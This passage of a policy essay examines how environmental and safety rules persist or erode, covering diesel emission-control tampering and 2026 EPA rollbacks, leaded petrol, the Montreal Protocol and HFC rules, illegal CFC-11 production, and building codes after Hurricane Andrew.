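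The narrow inlet could not stop drivers from using leaded fuel, but it made doing so harder while the fleet changed, and six out of seven vehicles in the survey were using the right fuel. The protection recovered because the government also controlled the fuel supply, where it had far fewer people to persuade.

### Diesel trucks, whose owners keep paying

Once unleaded was the only petrol on sale, owners didn't have to do anything more for a converter, but diesel emission controls need attention every few weeks. A modern diesel truck has a filter that traps soot and usually a system that sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The owner has to refill the fluid, look after the filter and replace sensors that fail. With these controls, according to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks*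 (2020), a new diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of nitrogen oxides a mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was normal in the 1980s.

The fluid is cheap. Environmental groups estimate that a gallon costs $3.50 and treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A long-haul truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel a year would need about $1,050 worth of fluid, and a pickup that burns 1,000 gallons would need $70 worth. Some owners have paid up to $4,500 to have the controls disabled, so repairs and lost working days must matter more to them than the price of the fluid. The EPA lists the cost and time of maintenance first among owners' motives, followed by fuel economy, power and a wish to customise the truck.

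The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had stripped the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, about 15% of those originally sold with them. Over their lifetimes, those trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as adding nine million legal pickups to the roads. The agency examined sales records from 26 companies and counted one truck for each piece of "delete" software sold, since sellers lock the software to a single vehicle. Some buyers may never have installed theirs, but the count covers only companies the agency had investigated and only trucks with the hardware fully removed or disabled, so the real total is probably higher. The software also switches off the dashboard warning light, so a later buyer can't detect the change by looking at the dashboard.

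The agency went after sellers because there were fewer of them than owners. By late 2020 it had settled more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. In 2026 the federal government largely gave up criminal enforcement, although the Clean Air Act had not changed. On 21 January the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems. CDLLife's *DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges for diesel deletes and tunes* (2026) quotes the department as saying that civil cases would continue "when appropriate". According to CBS News, a senior official had pushed to drop all the pending cases after changing his mind because of a new and untested defence argument.

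On 3 July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences. Guillén (2026), in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*, quotes his statement calling the convictions part of the "Weaponization and Stupidity" of the previous administration. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*, reports that one of the pardoned businesses took in $4.3 million in two years by remotely disabling trucks' pollution-monitoring software. Its owner had received four months in prison and a $25,000 fine. Trump had earlier pardoned another diesel mechanic. Jalopnik's *Trump Pardons Diesel Tuner Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act* points out that such pardons offer a way round the Act without asking Congress to change it.

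Will Humble, who heads the Arizona Public Health Association, told Reichley that because enforcement is discretionary, he does not expect lasting harm unless the next president has a similar agenda. That may be too optimistic. A new administration can resume prosecutions in a week, but a pickup that had its filter removed in 2026 may stay on the road without one into the 2040s unless a state inspector catches it or someone pays to refit it.

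### The proposal to drop the engine power limits

The government also has a way to make owners keep the system working that does not depend on prosecutors. The truck could run without the system, but when the fluid runs out or the system reports a fault, software reduces the engine's power and eventually the truck's speed. Engineers call this a derate.

On 9 July 2026, EPA (2026) proposed replacing this requirement with warning lights and sounds for newly made highway engines and new farm and construction equipment. It asked for comments on whether to let manufacturers do the same for trucks already in use. The proposal would also cancel longer emissions warranties due to start with 2027 models, and delay until 2030 a rule requiring emissions controls to last longer. The new 2027 limit on nitrogen oxides would stay, but manufacturers that cannot meet it could pay a penalty and keep selling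 engines.

Truckers and farmers have a real grievance about the power limits. A loaded truck that suddenly slows on a highway is dangerous, and a tractor that stops in the middle of a harvest is expensive. The fault is often in the fluid system itself, so an owner who has done everything right can still lose a day's work. *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that operators call the limits disruptive and that the EPA estimates its proposal would save between $4,130 and $6,152 per engine. In *Advocacy Supports EPA Delay of Tier 4 Requirements* (2026), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms inside the federal government, urges the EPA to drop the fluid requirement altogether. False alarms should also trouble supporters of strict controls, because an alarm that stops a truck gives an honest owner a reason to pay to have the emissions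 controls removed or disabled.

The savings, which come mainly from the shorter warranties, are less certain than they sound. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes in *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026) that the EPA concedes higher operating costs would offset much of what buyers save on the purchase price.

Health and environmental groups object most to the end of the power limits, which they describe as the main way to make sure owners comply. Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association told Reichley that the standards "are only as good as their enforcement". Eight of the groups say in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that a truck without fluid can emit up to 100 times as much nitrogen oxide, and that the EPA did not try to estimate how many drivers would stop using it. They therefore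 modelled two cases, and calculate that there would be between 16,200 and 37,300 additional early deaths by 2055 if 2% of heavy trucks ran without fluid, and between 156,000 and 347,000 if 20% did. A coalition of states and cities also opposes the proposal.

The EPA says in its fact sheet, *Proposed Rule* (2026), that in 2055 the revised rule would keep nearly 90% of the nitrogen oxide reductions expected from the original. That figure can hold only if drivers keep buying fluid when their sole prompts are a warning light and a buzzer. The shares of 2% and 20% are assumptions, but the petrol record offers a rough check on them. About one driver in seven misfuelled to save some $35 a year, even though garages were banned from tampering and the car's fuel inlet made misfuelling harder. Trucking companies may behave better than private motorists because they have contracts, insurers and roadside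 inspections to consider, but 2% still looks low.

A narrower fix was available. In March 2026 the EPA told manufacturers they could replace the sensors that check the quality of diesel exhaust fluid, which had been giving false readings, with sensors that measure nitrogen oxides. If false alarms are the main problem, better sensors would resolve most of the truckers' complaint and keep what makes owners comply.

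The proposal was still not final in the second half of November 2026. On 16 November, Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) reported that truck fleets were waiting for the final rule as the 2027 model year approached. On 24 November, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) reported that truck and engine makers were divided over how to prepare. Van Ness Feldman says the current power limits may continue through the 2028 model year if the agency adopts the rule as proposed.

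This case partly resembles the removal of lead from gasoline. Most engine makers have already designed engines that meet the 2027 limit, and the EPA expects them to keep those designs through 2029. The money they spent on the designs helps protect the limit on new engines, and the penalties for companies that miss it are meant to keep them from undercutting the rest. But engine makers don't lose sales when a driver lets the exhaust fluid run out three years later. Apart from the companies that sell the fluid, most of those with money at stake in whether the controls keep running would rather switch them off.

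States could fill some of the gap. The Clean Air Act restricts their power to set standards for new vehicles but lets them regulate vehicles already in use. Van Ness Feldman expects state inspections would at least require drivers to deal with a warning light before renewing a registration. That would protect people in states that inspect diesel trucks, and trucks cross state lines.

### The last countries to drop leaded petrol

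The rest of the world took much longer. When UNEP helped launch a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, more than 100 countries still sold it, nearly all of them poor or middle-income. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in Dakar in 2001 to phase it out, and the region had finished by the start of 2006. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016, some years before Algeria.

Several things made it easier for latecomers to switch to unleaded petrol. By the 2000s the large carmakers were building most of their petrol cars with catalytic converters, so countries that imported cars, new or second-hand, needed unleaded petrol whatever their own laws required. Many African countries had no refinery and could switch by ordering unleaded petrol instead. Refineries elsewhere had already developed substitutes for lead. UNEP and its partners, who included oil and car companies, gave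 technical advice and addressed the common fear that older engines would break down without lead.

Countries with old state refineries had a harder time removing lead because they had to find the money for new equipment. Sellers of lead additives also fought to keep their remaining markets. Innospec, the last large maker of the additive for cars, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, since they affected most countries in the same few years.

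A government that wanted to bring back leaded fuel today could buy the additive, which is still made for small aircraft. But the fuel would damage drivers' cars, and refineries no longer need lead. The US government tried to return to lead in 1981, when doing so was still cheap for many refineries.

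## Giving producers a stake in the rule: refrigerants after the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. A team led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, so they were themselves a safety measure. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

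Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and together they have ended about 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. No member has withdrawn, although any may do so on a year's notice once it has belonged for four years.

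Much of this record comes from arrangements that gave countries and chemical companies something to lose by going back. Those arrangements have limits. In 2026 the US government loosened a rule on newer refrigerants over the objections of companies that had spent heavily to comply with it.

### Why joining cost less than staying out

A country that stayed out of the treaty could go on using cheap CFCs while other countries paid to protect the ozone layer. To prevent this, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was meeting the same limits.

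Suppose a country outside the treaty exports 200,000 refrigerators a year to members and earns $15 on each. Converting its factory would cost $12 million. Staying out saves that money but loses $3 million a year in export earnings, so the country is worse off after four years. If members bought only 50,000 of its refrigerators a year, the losses would take 16 years to exceed the savings. The penalty for staying out therefore grows as more countries join, much as each purchase of a braked saw made the next more likely in Arthur's model.

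Poorer countries got two further incentives. Those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person had ten extra years to comply, and some people have proposed copying this staged timetable for AI chips. From 1991, richer members also paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching and has approved more than $4 billion in projects. The fund pays producers as well as users, and in 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million in instalments to close its CFC factories.

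The threat of lost trade and the offer of money seem to have worked on different countries. Taiwan could not join the treaty because the UN does not recognise it, and it got no money from the Fund, but it still gave up CFCs on the treaty's timetable to protect its exports. China and India had huge home markets and less to fear from losing foreign customers, and both refused to join until richer countries promised to pay. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

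The treaty's procedure also made it easier to tighten the rules than to block a tightening. Members can shorten the phase-out schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The change binds every member after about six months, without ratification by national parliaments. Members have always reached consensus instead of voting, but a government that objects alone knows the others could outvote it. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries up to 1996. If members can't agree on a change, the existing schedule stands. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

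### Why DuPont stopped opposing limits

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence fell short. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Two years later, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further rules. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted the idea of international limits on growth in CFC production, and DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

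One explanation for producers' support of the limits is profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with many suppliers, and the substitutes would sell for several times as much. The limits could also make CFCs more profitable until they were phased out. If a cap halves sales from 100 million pounds to 50 million and the price rises from 60 cents a pound to $2, producers' revenue rises from $60 million to $100 million. The US government gave existing producers their production quotas free, and Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, at $1.37 a pound for the most common ones, partly to recover this windfall.

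But profit does not explain the timing well. DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and had nothing ready to sell in 1986. ICI, a British chemical company, could also make substitutes, yet it and other European producers lobbied against deep cuts. Producers also could not count on keeping their customers. Most electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC switched to water-based cleaning or found they could skip cleaning altogether.

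DuPont's fear of rules that would apply only in the United States better explains why it differed from ICI. American producers had lost their spray-can market in 1978, while European ones kept most of theirs. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make the EPA regulate CFCs, and the resulting timetable gave the agency until late 1987 to decide. An international limit would at least apply to DuPont's competitors too.

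New scientific evidence explains DuPont's second move. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still unknown when the Alliance changed its position a year later. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. DuPont announced its exit nine days later. Its market, its rivals and the treaty had not changed since the chairman's letter.

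The threat of US-only rules probably led DuPont to accept limits, and the evidence led it to accept a ban. Profit mattered more afterwards, because companies that had built plants to make substitutes lost money whenever a government let users stay with the old chemicals.

### How each substitute led to another problem

A refrigerant is hard to change once people own equipment that runs on it. Engineers choose the compressor, its oil and the strength of the pipes to suit one refrigerant's pressure and chemistry, and technicians buy tools to match. An air conditioner sold this year therefore creates demand for its refrigerant for 15 years or more.

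The table shows the main steps. Ozone harm is measured relative to CFC-11, an early CFC. Global warming potential (GWP) is the warming a kilogram of a refrigerant causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

| Refrigerant | Ozone harm | GWP | Problem it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 (a CFC) | 1 | 10,900 | Destroys ozone |
| R-22 (a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, or HCFC) | 0.055 | 1,810 | Still destroys some ozone |
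| R-410A (a blend of hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs) | 0 | 2,088 | Warms the climate |
| R-454B (an HFC blended with a hydrofluoroolefin, or HFO) | 0 | 466 | Mildly flammable; partly breaks down into a long-lasting acid |
| Carbon dioxide | 0 | 1 | Needs very high pressure; less efficient in hot places |

HCFCs mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, and HFCs contain no chlorine. But R-410A, which replaced R-22 in American home air conditioners, warms the climate slightly more per kilogram than R-22. The Multilateral Fund paid many factories in poorer countries to convert from CFCs to HCFCs, and later paid to convert some of them again.

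Some of this was avoidable. In 1993 a small East German company, working with Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone and have little effect on the climate. Most new home refrigerators worldwide now use the hydrocarbon isobutane. The United States did not approve it for home refrigerators until 2011, largely because it is flammable. But waiting for a perfect substitute in 1990 would have prolonged the use of CFCs by years, and hydrocarbons were less practical for large supermarkets, where a leak could release hundreds of kilograms of flammable gas.

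In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to extend the treaty to HFCs, although these do not damage ozone. Under the Kigali Amendment, richer countries will cut HFC use by 85% by 2036, and most others by 80% by 2045. The United States passed its own law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, in 2020, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) attributes the Act's unusual support from both parties to the fact that companies making the new coolants have plants all over the country.

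In the AIM Act, Congress itself set a falling cap on how much new HFC companies may make or import, weighted by its effect on the climate. The cap is 60% of the baseline now, drops to 30% in 2029 and reaches 15% in 2036, where it stays. The Act also lets the EPA decide whether and how to restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to such rules, rejected a claim that Congress had given the EPA too much power, but struck down two EPA measures on how companies distribute HFCs. In June 2026, the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that upheld the way the agency implements the Act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

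### Refrigerant banks

Scientists use the word bank for the refrigerant that companies have produced but that has not yet escaped, most of it in old appliances and insulating foam. It leaks slowly, and much of the rest escapes when people scrap the equipment. Emissions from leaks in a given year are

emissions = share of the bank that leaks × size of the bank.

A country with 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its equipment and a 5% annual leak rate emits 500 tonnes in the first year after it ends production. Ten years later, the equipment still holds about 6,000 tonnes and emits about 300 tonnes a year.

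The Montreal Protocol limits the production and trade of CFCs, but it doesn't require anyone to collect the CFCs still held in existing equipment and insulation foam, known as banks. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that if the remaining banks aren't collected, they could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and have the same warming effect as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

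Banks of the old chemical also keep up demand for it, because owners want to refill leaking equipment. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States, where the tax had raised its price and millions of car air conditioners still ran on it.

Some air conditioners in the United States continued to use R-22 long after the EPA restricted it. From 2010 the agency stopped companies selling new air conditioners charged with R-22, but manufacturers could still sell empty outdoor units for contractors to fill on site. An industry commenter told the EPA that over 15% of home and small commercial systems still use R-22, and that the figure would be near zero if owners had had to replace whole systems. In *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the text of a rule published in May, the EPA views the same figures favorably. It says that owners got a cheaper repair,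 recycled R-22 kept old machines running after production and import ended in 2020, and the market moved to R-410A anyway.

The EPA is now following the same policy with R-410A, though some manufacturers object that it is a loophole. A homeowner may replace either the outdoor unit or the indoor coil with an R-410A part, but replacing both counts as installing a new system, which must use a newer refrigerant. This slows the transition but probably makes it easier to defend, since few voters will fight a rule that lets them keep a working air conditioner.

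### The factories that went back to CFC-11

The largest known violation since the worldwide end of legal CFC production involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production of it after 2006, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since 2012.

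The team estimated emissions from the amount of CFC-11 in the air. The atmosphere held roughly 5.4 million tonnes, and sunlight destroyed about a fiftieth of it, or 105,000 tonnes, each year. If the total was falling by 50,000 tonnes a year, then about 55,000 tonnes must have been entering the air, mostly from banks. After 2012 the fall slowed by about half. Changes in the wind could explain some of that, so the team looked for other evidence. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by half, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. The team estimated that emissions had gone up by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

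Locating the source required stations closer to it. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 spiked when the wind blew from certain directions. They traced the air back with weather models and found in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest remains unexplained, partly because many other countries had no station close enough to detect their emissions.

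In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 of the Chinese foam companies it had contacted, across ten provinces, had admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative, an HCFC. China was already cutting the supply of that HCFC, which made CFC-11 attractive again.

China inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. But the illegal foam is still in buildings. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated that this foam and other products of the new production had added as much as 112,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in the region.

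The treaty's reporting system had missed all this because it relied on governments reporting what they knew. Air monitoring worked because it needed no cooperation from the violators, and because laboratories had been measuring CFC-11 for decades and could recognise a small change. Even so, the first published warning came more than five years after the rise began. The government that had to act was willing to, but the monitoring network could not have forced it.

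### The 2026 rollback of the HFC rule

In 2023 the EPA used its power over particular kinds of equipment to limit the refrigerants in new systems. For large supermarket systems it banned refrigerants with a GWP of 150 or more from January 2027, and for smaller ones it set the limit at 300. Most stores were buying HFC blends with a GWP of about 1,400 or higher, and supermarket systems leak a lot. A system that holds 1,000 kilograms and loses a fifth of it each year emits the equivalent of 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at a GWP of 1,400, compared with less than 30 tonnes under the 2023 limit.

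On 21 May 2026 the EPA raised the limit on the global warming potential of supermarket refrigerants to 1,400 until 2032, when the 2023 limits return. It did the same for the smaller remote units common in convenience stores, and set an interim limit of 700 for cold storage warehouses. Contractors may keep installing R-410A home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 until the stock runs out. Chipmakers have until 2030 to change some of their cooling equipment, and makers of laboratory centrifuges have until 2028.

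Supermarkets had asked for the delay. They told the EPA that carbon dioxide systems cost more, use about 20% more energy in the Southeast and need technicians who are scarce in many regions. They also argued that local building codes might not yet allow mildly flammable refrigerants, and that future rules on persistent fluorinated chemicals could force them to switch again. The EPA accepted much of this. It agreed that substitutes were available, but concluded that some stores needed more time to install them.

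In opposing comments, manufacturers and others said that 49 states already allowed mildly flammable refrigerants in some form, that nobody had identified a local government that banned them where the state did not, and that flammability codes had never applied to carbon dioxide. They added that carbon dioxide systems were getting cheaper and already worked in warm regions. The EPA conceded that building codes had changed rapidly but answered that permits could still be slow. Slow permits are a reason to give extra time in the places that have them, but it is harder to see why they justify five years for the whole country.

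EPA expects the rule to save $976 million between 2026 and 2050, which it annualizes to $56 million a year. If stores passed all of that on, each American household would save less than 50 cents a year. EPA nevertheless claims in a fact sheet issued with the rule that grocery stores could not have afforded equipment to store perishable food under the old deadlines. The savings estimate leaves out the cost to manufacturers, any rise in HFC prices and the damage from extra emissions.

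The looser limits for supermarkets could well increase emissions until around 2029, when the EPA projects that demand for HFCs will pass the cap set by Congress. The EPA argues that the cap limits the total whatever supermarkets do, but this is true only once demand reaches the cap, because more HFC for supermarkets then means less for everyone else.

### Who sued to keep the old deadlines

The companies that had prepared for the 2023 deadlines made the same argument as large refiners in 1982. According to Chemnick, the refrigeration company HillPhoenix had tripled its workforce at a factory in Georgia to build carbon dioxide systems. John Hurst, who heads the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, said the delay meant "you’re basically rewarding the companies that did not invest" and would let foreign manufacturers keep selling older equipment. CFC producers and users founded his organisation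 in 1980, under a different name, to fight regulation.

The EPA replied that the new rule doesn't stop anyone from selling the newer equipment. This overlooks that the investors had been counting on their competitors having to stop selling the cheaper kind. One manufacturer told the agency that demand had dropped significantly after the rule was proposed. It stopped hiring production workers, lost about a tenth of its hourly workforce and closed for the last two weeks of 2025, months before the rule was final.

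Those investments count for less in court than in politics. American courts require an agency that changes a policy to consider the money people spent relying on the old rule, but not to protect it. The EPA acknowledged the losses, said it lacked the data to quantify them and went ahead with the change.

Some opponents of the 2023 rule told the EPA that refrigerant producers and equipment makers were "rent seeking", meaning that they were using regulation to raise prices at consumers' expense. Giving producers a stake does create this danger, because companies that profit from a rule will defend it whether or not it is worth the cost. But the opponents included buyers with an equally direct interest in cheaper equipment, so either side's motives are weak evidence of whether the rule was worth the cost.

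The distributors and contractors who sell and repair air conditioners had more mixed interests. Many had asked for the relief on old R-410A stock, and when three of their trade associations petitioned the D.C. Circuit in June, they challenged only portions of the rule. Slone (2026), in *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*, reports their argument that the commercial delay could raise HFC costs, strain supply and leave contractors uncertain. Because the supply of HFCs is capped, when supermarkets buy more, less is left for repairing home air conditioners. HARDI, the association that represents distributors, warned in *EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026) that the extra demand would probably lead to new restrictions later. HARDI had also been among the challengers in the 2023 case, when it wanted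 the EPA to do less.

The Alliance and the main manufacturers' association filed their own petition the next day. According to the Climate Litigation Database, it covers supermarkets, remote units and the date the looser limits took effect. Under the AIM Act, no rule restricting HFCs in particular equipment may take effect until a year after the EPA issues "the applicable rule". The agency set a wait of only 60 days for the looser limits, arguing that the applicable rule is the 2023 rule and that the one-year wait protects companies only from new burdens. Manufacturers answered that a sudden relaxation can hurt them as much as a sudden restriction.

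Environmental groups and states followed. NRDC (2026) petitioned on 20 July, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a petition a day later for 18 states, Washington, D.C. and New York City. *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026) reports their argument that the delay harms the environment and will raise grocery prices.

Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance had visited in 2025, sued from the other side, challenging the warehouse limits together with a trade association. McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reports that Alta thinks the EPA relaxed its rules too little.

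In August the manufacturers asked the court to expedite the case. Their claim about the one-year wait could become moot before the judges reach it, because the year ends in May 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Their proposed schedule would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027. The challenges were still pending in November, and the looser limits have applied since 27 July.

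Sunk investment therefore produced organised defenders in 2026, as it had in 1982, but they did not stop the government. Two parts of the system held. The EPA left the cap alone because only Congress can change it. It also refused requests to let companies make new R-410A systems for homes, noting that American manufacturers were already supplying equipment that used the newer refrigerants. The deadline for those home systems had passed in January 2025, while the supermarket deadline was still seven months away when the EPA moved it. However, the EPA also loosened the limit for remote units, which had already taken effect.

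A supermarket that installs an HFC system in 2028 may still need to refill it in the 2040s, when the national cap will be only 15% of the baseline. The owner will then have a reason to ask Congress for a higher cap.

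## Writing protection into construction: building codes

A supermarket may replace its refrigeration system every couple of decades, but the building around it can stand for a century. If builders fasten the roof well enough to survive a hurricane, it stays that way even if the state legislature later weakens the building code. But weak construction lasts just as long, and legislators can loosen the rules for new buildings at any time.

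### How a model code becomes law

American building codes begin as model codes published by the International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit association. These model codes have no legal force on their own. The two most important for housing are the International Residential Code, for houses with one or two homes, and the International Building Code, for larger buildings. Despite the names, almost nobody outside the United States uses them. The ICC revises the International Building Code every three years. Most states then adopt some edition, often late and with changes, as Potter (2026) explains in *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?* Some cities add stricter rules, and a few states leave certain kinds of building to local governments. European lawmakers likewise rely on standards bodies for the technical detail of their AI law.

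The local building department does most of the enforcing. A builder submits plans and gets a permit, and inspectors visit at set stages, including one before wallboard hides the frame. At the end the department issues a certificate of occupancy, without which nobody may legally move in. Banks and insurers can add pressure by refusing to deal with a building that lacks these documents. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, can similarly set conditions for the homes it covers.

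Opponents can stop a requirement at several of these steps. They can fight it at the ICC, persuade a state to remove it when adopting the model code, or leave it in the law and cut the number of inspectors.

### What a finished building keeps

Hurricane straps are metal strips that tie a roof to the walls below it. They cost little to install while the frame is open, but removing them later would mean cutting into ceilings. Because straps need no fuel, fluid or maintenance, the yearly saving in the lock-in inequality is zero and can never cover the cost of removal.

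Suppose a state has a million homes, all with straps, and builders add 15,000 a year. The legislature drops the strap requirement, and a later legislature restores it after five years. If every builder leaves the straps out during those years, the state ends up with 75,000 weaker homes, or 7% of the total. The other 93% still have their straps. But restoring the code does not repair the 75,000, which may stand for 50 years or more.

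Steel and concrete need some upkeep. In June 2021 part of Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, near Miami, collapsed and killed 98 people. Water had been corroding the steel in its concrete, and the owners had spent years arguing over repairs. Federal investigators found that the original design had fallen short of the code of its day. Miami-Dade County has since strengthened its programme for rechecking older buildings, according to the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story*.

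### How much damage codes prevent

The best evidence comes from Florida, which replaced its local codes with a strict statewide one in 2001. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) measured the code's effect on wind damage using ten years of insurance payouts, a period that included seven hurricanes in 2004 and 2005. They found that the code cut losses by up to 72%, saved $6 for each $1 of added building cost, and paid for itself in about eight years.

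These payouts come from real storms, which makes them stronger evidence than a simulation. But a house built in 2003 had a newer roof in 2004 than one built in 1985, and would probably have done better under any code. Researchers can adjust for age only imperfectly, and 72% is the top of the range. Even half that reduction would justify the code at the study's estimate of its cost.

A stronger roof that pays for itself in eight years is a good investment over the life of a house, but the first buyer may not stay that long. An owner who sells after five years recovers the cost only if the next buyer will pay more for added strength they can't see. Without a code, builders therefore have little reason to offer stronger roofs.

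The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that adopting the 2018 model codes saves $11 nationwide for every $1 spent. Building Design+Construction's *Hazard mitigation provisions in codes save lives and protect property* gives separate returns of $6 for floods, $10 for hurricanes and $12 for earthquakes. The institute counted avoided deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, lost business and repairs, so its ratio depends partly on the dollar value it assigned to a life.

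The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) modelled 18.1 million buildings built after 2000 and estimated how much more damage they would have suffered without modern codes. It counted only damage to the buildings and their contents. About half showed some saving, Security Magazine reports, and the total came to $1.6 billion a year. The figures in FEMA's *Building Codes Save* work out at an average saving of about $616 a year for each building in the flood estimate, $120 for hurricane wind and $25 for earthquakes. The earthquake figure is low because it averages the savings from a rare disaster over many years without one. The benefit also looks small to a politician, who can expect to leave office before the earthquake comes.

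FEMA projects that the savings will reach nearly $3.2 billion a year by 2040 as more buildings meet the codes. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the builders' main lobby, accepted that codes make buildings more resilient but objected to the study's treatment of costs in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020). The complaint is fair to the extent that avoided losses alone cannot show whether a code is worth its price. The Florida study addresses that question by comparing the losses with the cost.

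### What Hurricane Andrew uncovered

Before 1992 Dade County, which includes Miami, had one of the toughest building codes in the country. In August of that year Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes and damaged about 100,000 more. Engineers who examined the wreckage found roof panels whose nails or staples had missed the timbers underneath. A grand jury blamed careless builders and poor inspection, and the insurance industry estimated that about a quarter of its losses came from construction that broke the county's code.

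Dade County's building code was still in force when Hurricane Andrew struck in 1992, but builders had not always followed it. South Florida had grown quickly through decades without a storm that strong, and a missed nail does no harm on an ordinary day. Once the roof covering is on, neither the buyer nor the inspector's manager can see the mistake. The hurricane exposed these defects all at once.

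Potter argues that if codes disappeared, lenders, insurers and engineers' legal duties would still impose many of the same requirements. That is probably true of large buildings, where one insurer may carry a big risk and send its own engineer. Hurricane Andrew is evidence against it for ordinary houses. Insurers had covered the homes in its path for years without noticing how badly many were built, and The Journalist's Resource notes that the storm put 11 insurance companies out of business.

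Afterwards, the insurance industry began grading local building departments on the codes they had adopted and how well they enforced them, and insurers could reflect the grades in their premiums. Verisk, which produces the grades, says they have helped to raise standards in practice. Florida required licensed inspectors along with its new code. The ICC, which has an interest in selling codes, estimates that good enforcement reduces losses by a further 15% to 25%.

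Even Florida's code has needed defending. In 2017 legislators considered loosening its link to the national model codes, and the safety group FLASH responded with *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017). The legislature loosened the link anyway. Florida now updates its own code and reviews new model codes for changes worth adopting, instead of starting again from each new edition.

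### Turkey's amnesties

Shortly before the 2018 election, Turkey's government offered an amnesty for illegal buildings. Owners could pay a fee to register a building that had no permit or broke the terms of one. No engineer had to check the structure, and the law made owners responsible for earthquake resistance. Earlier governments had offered amnesties too.

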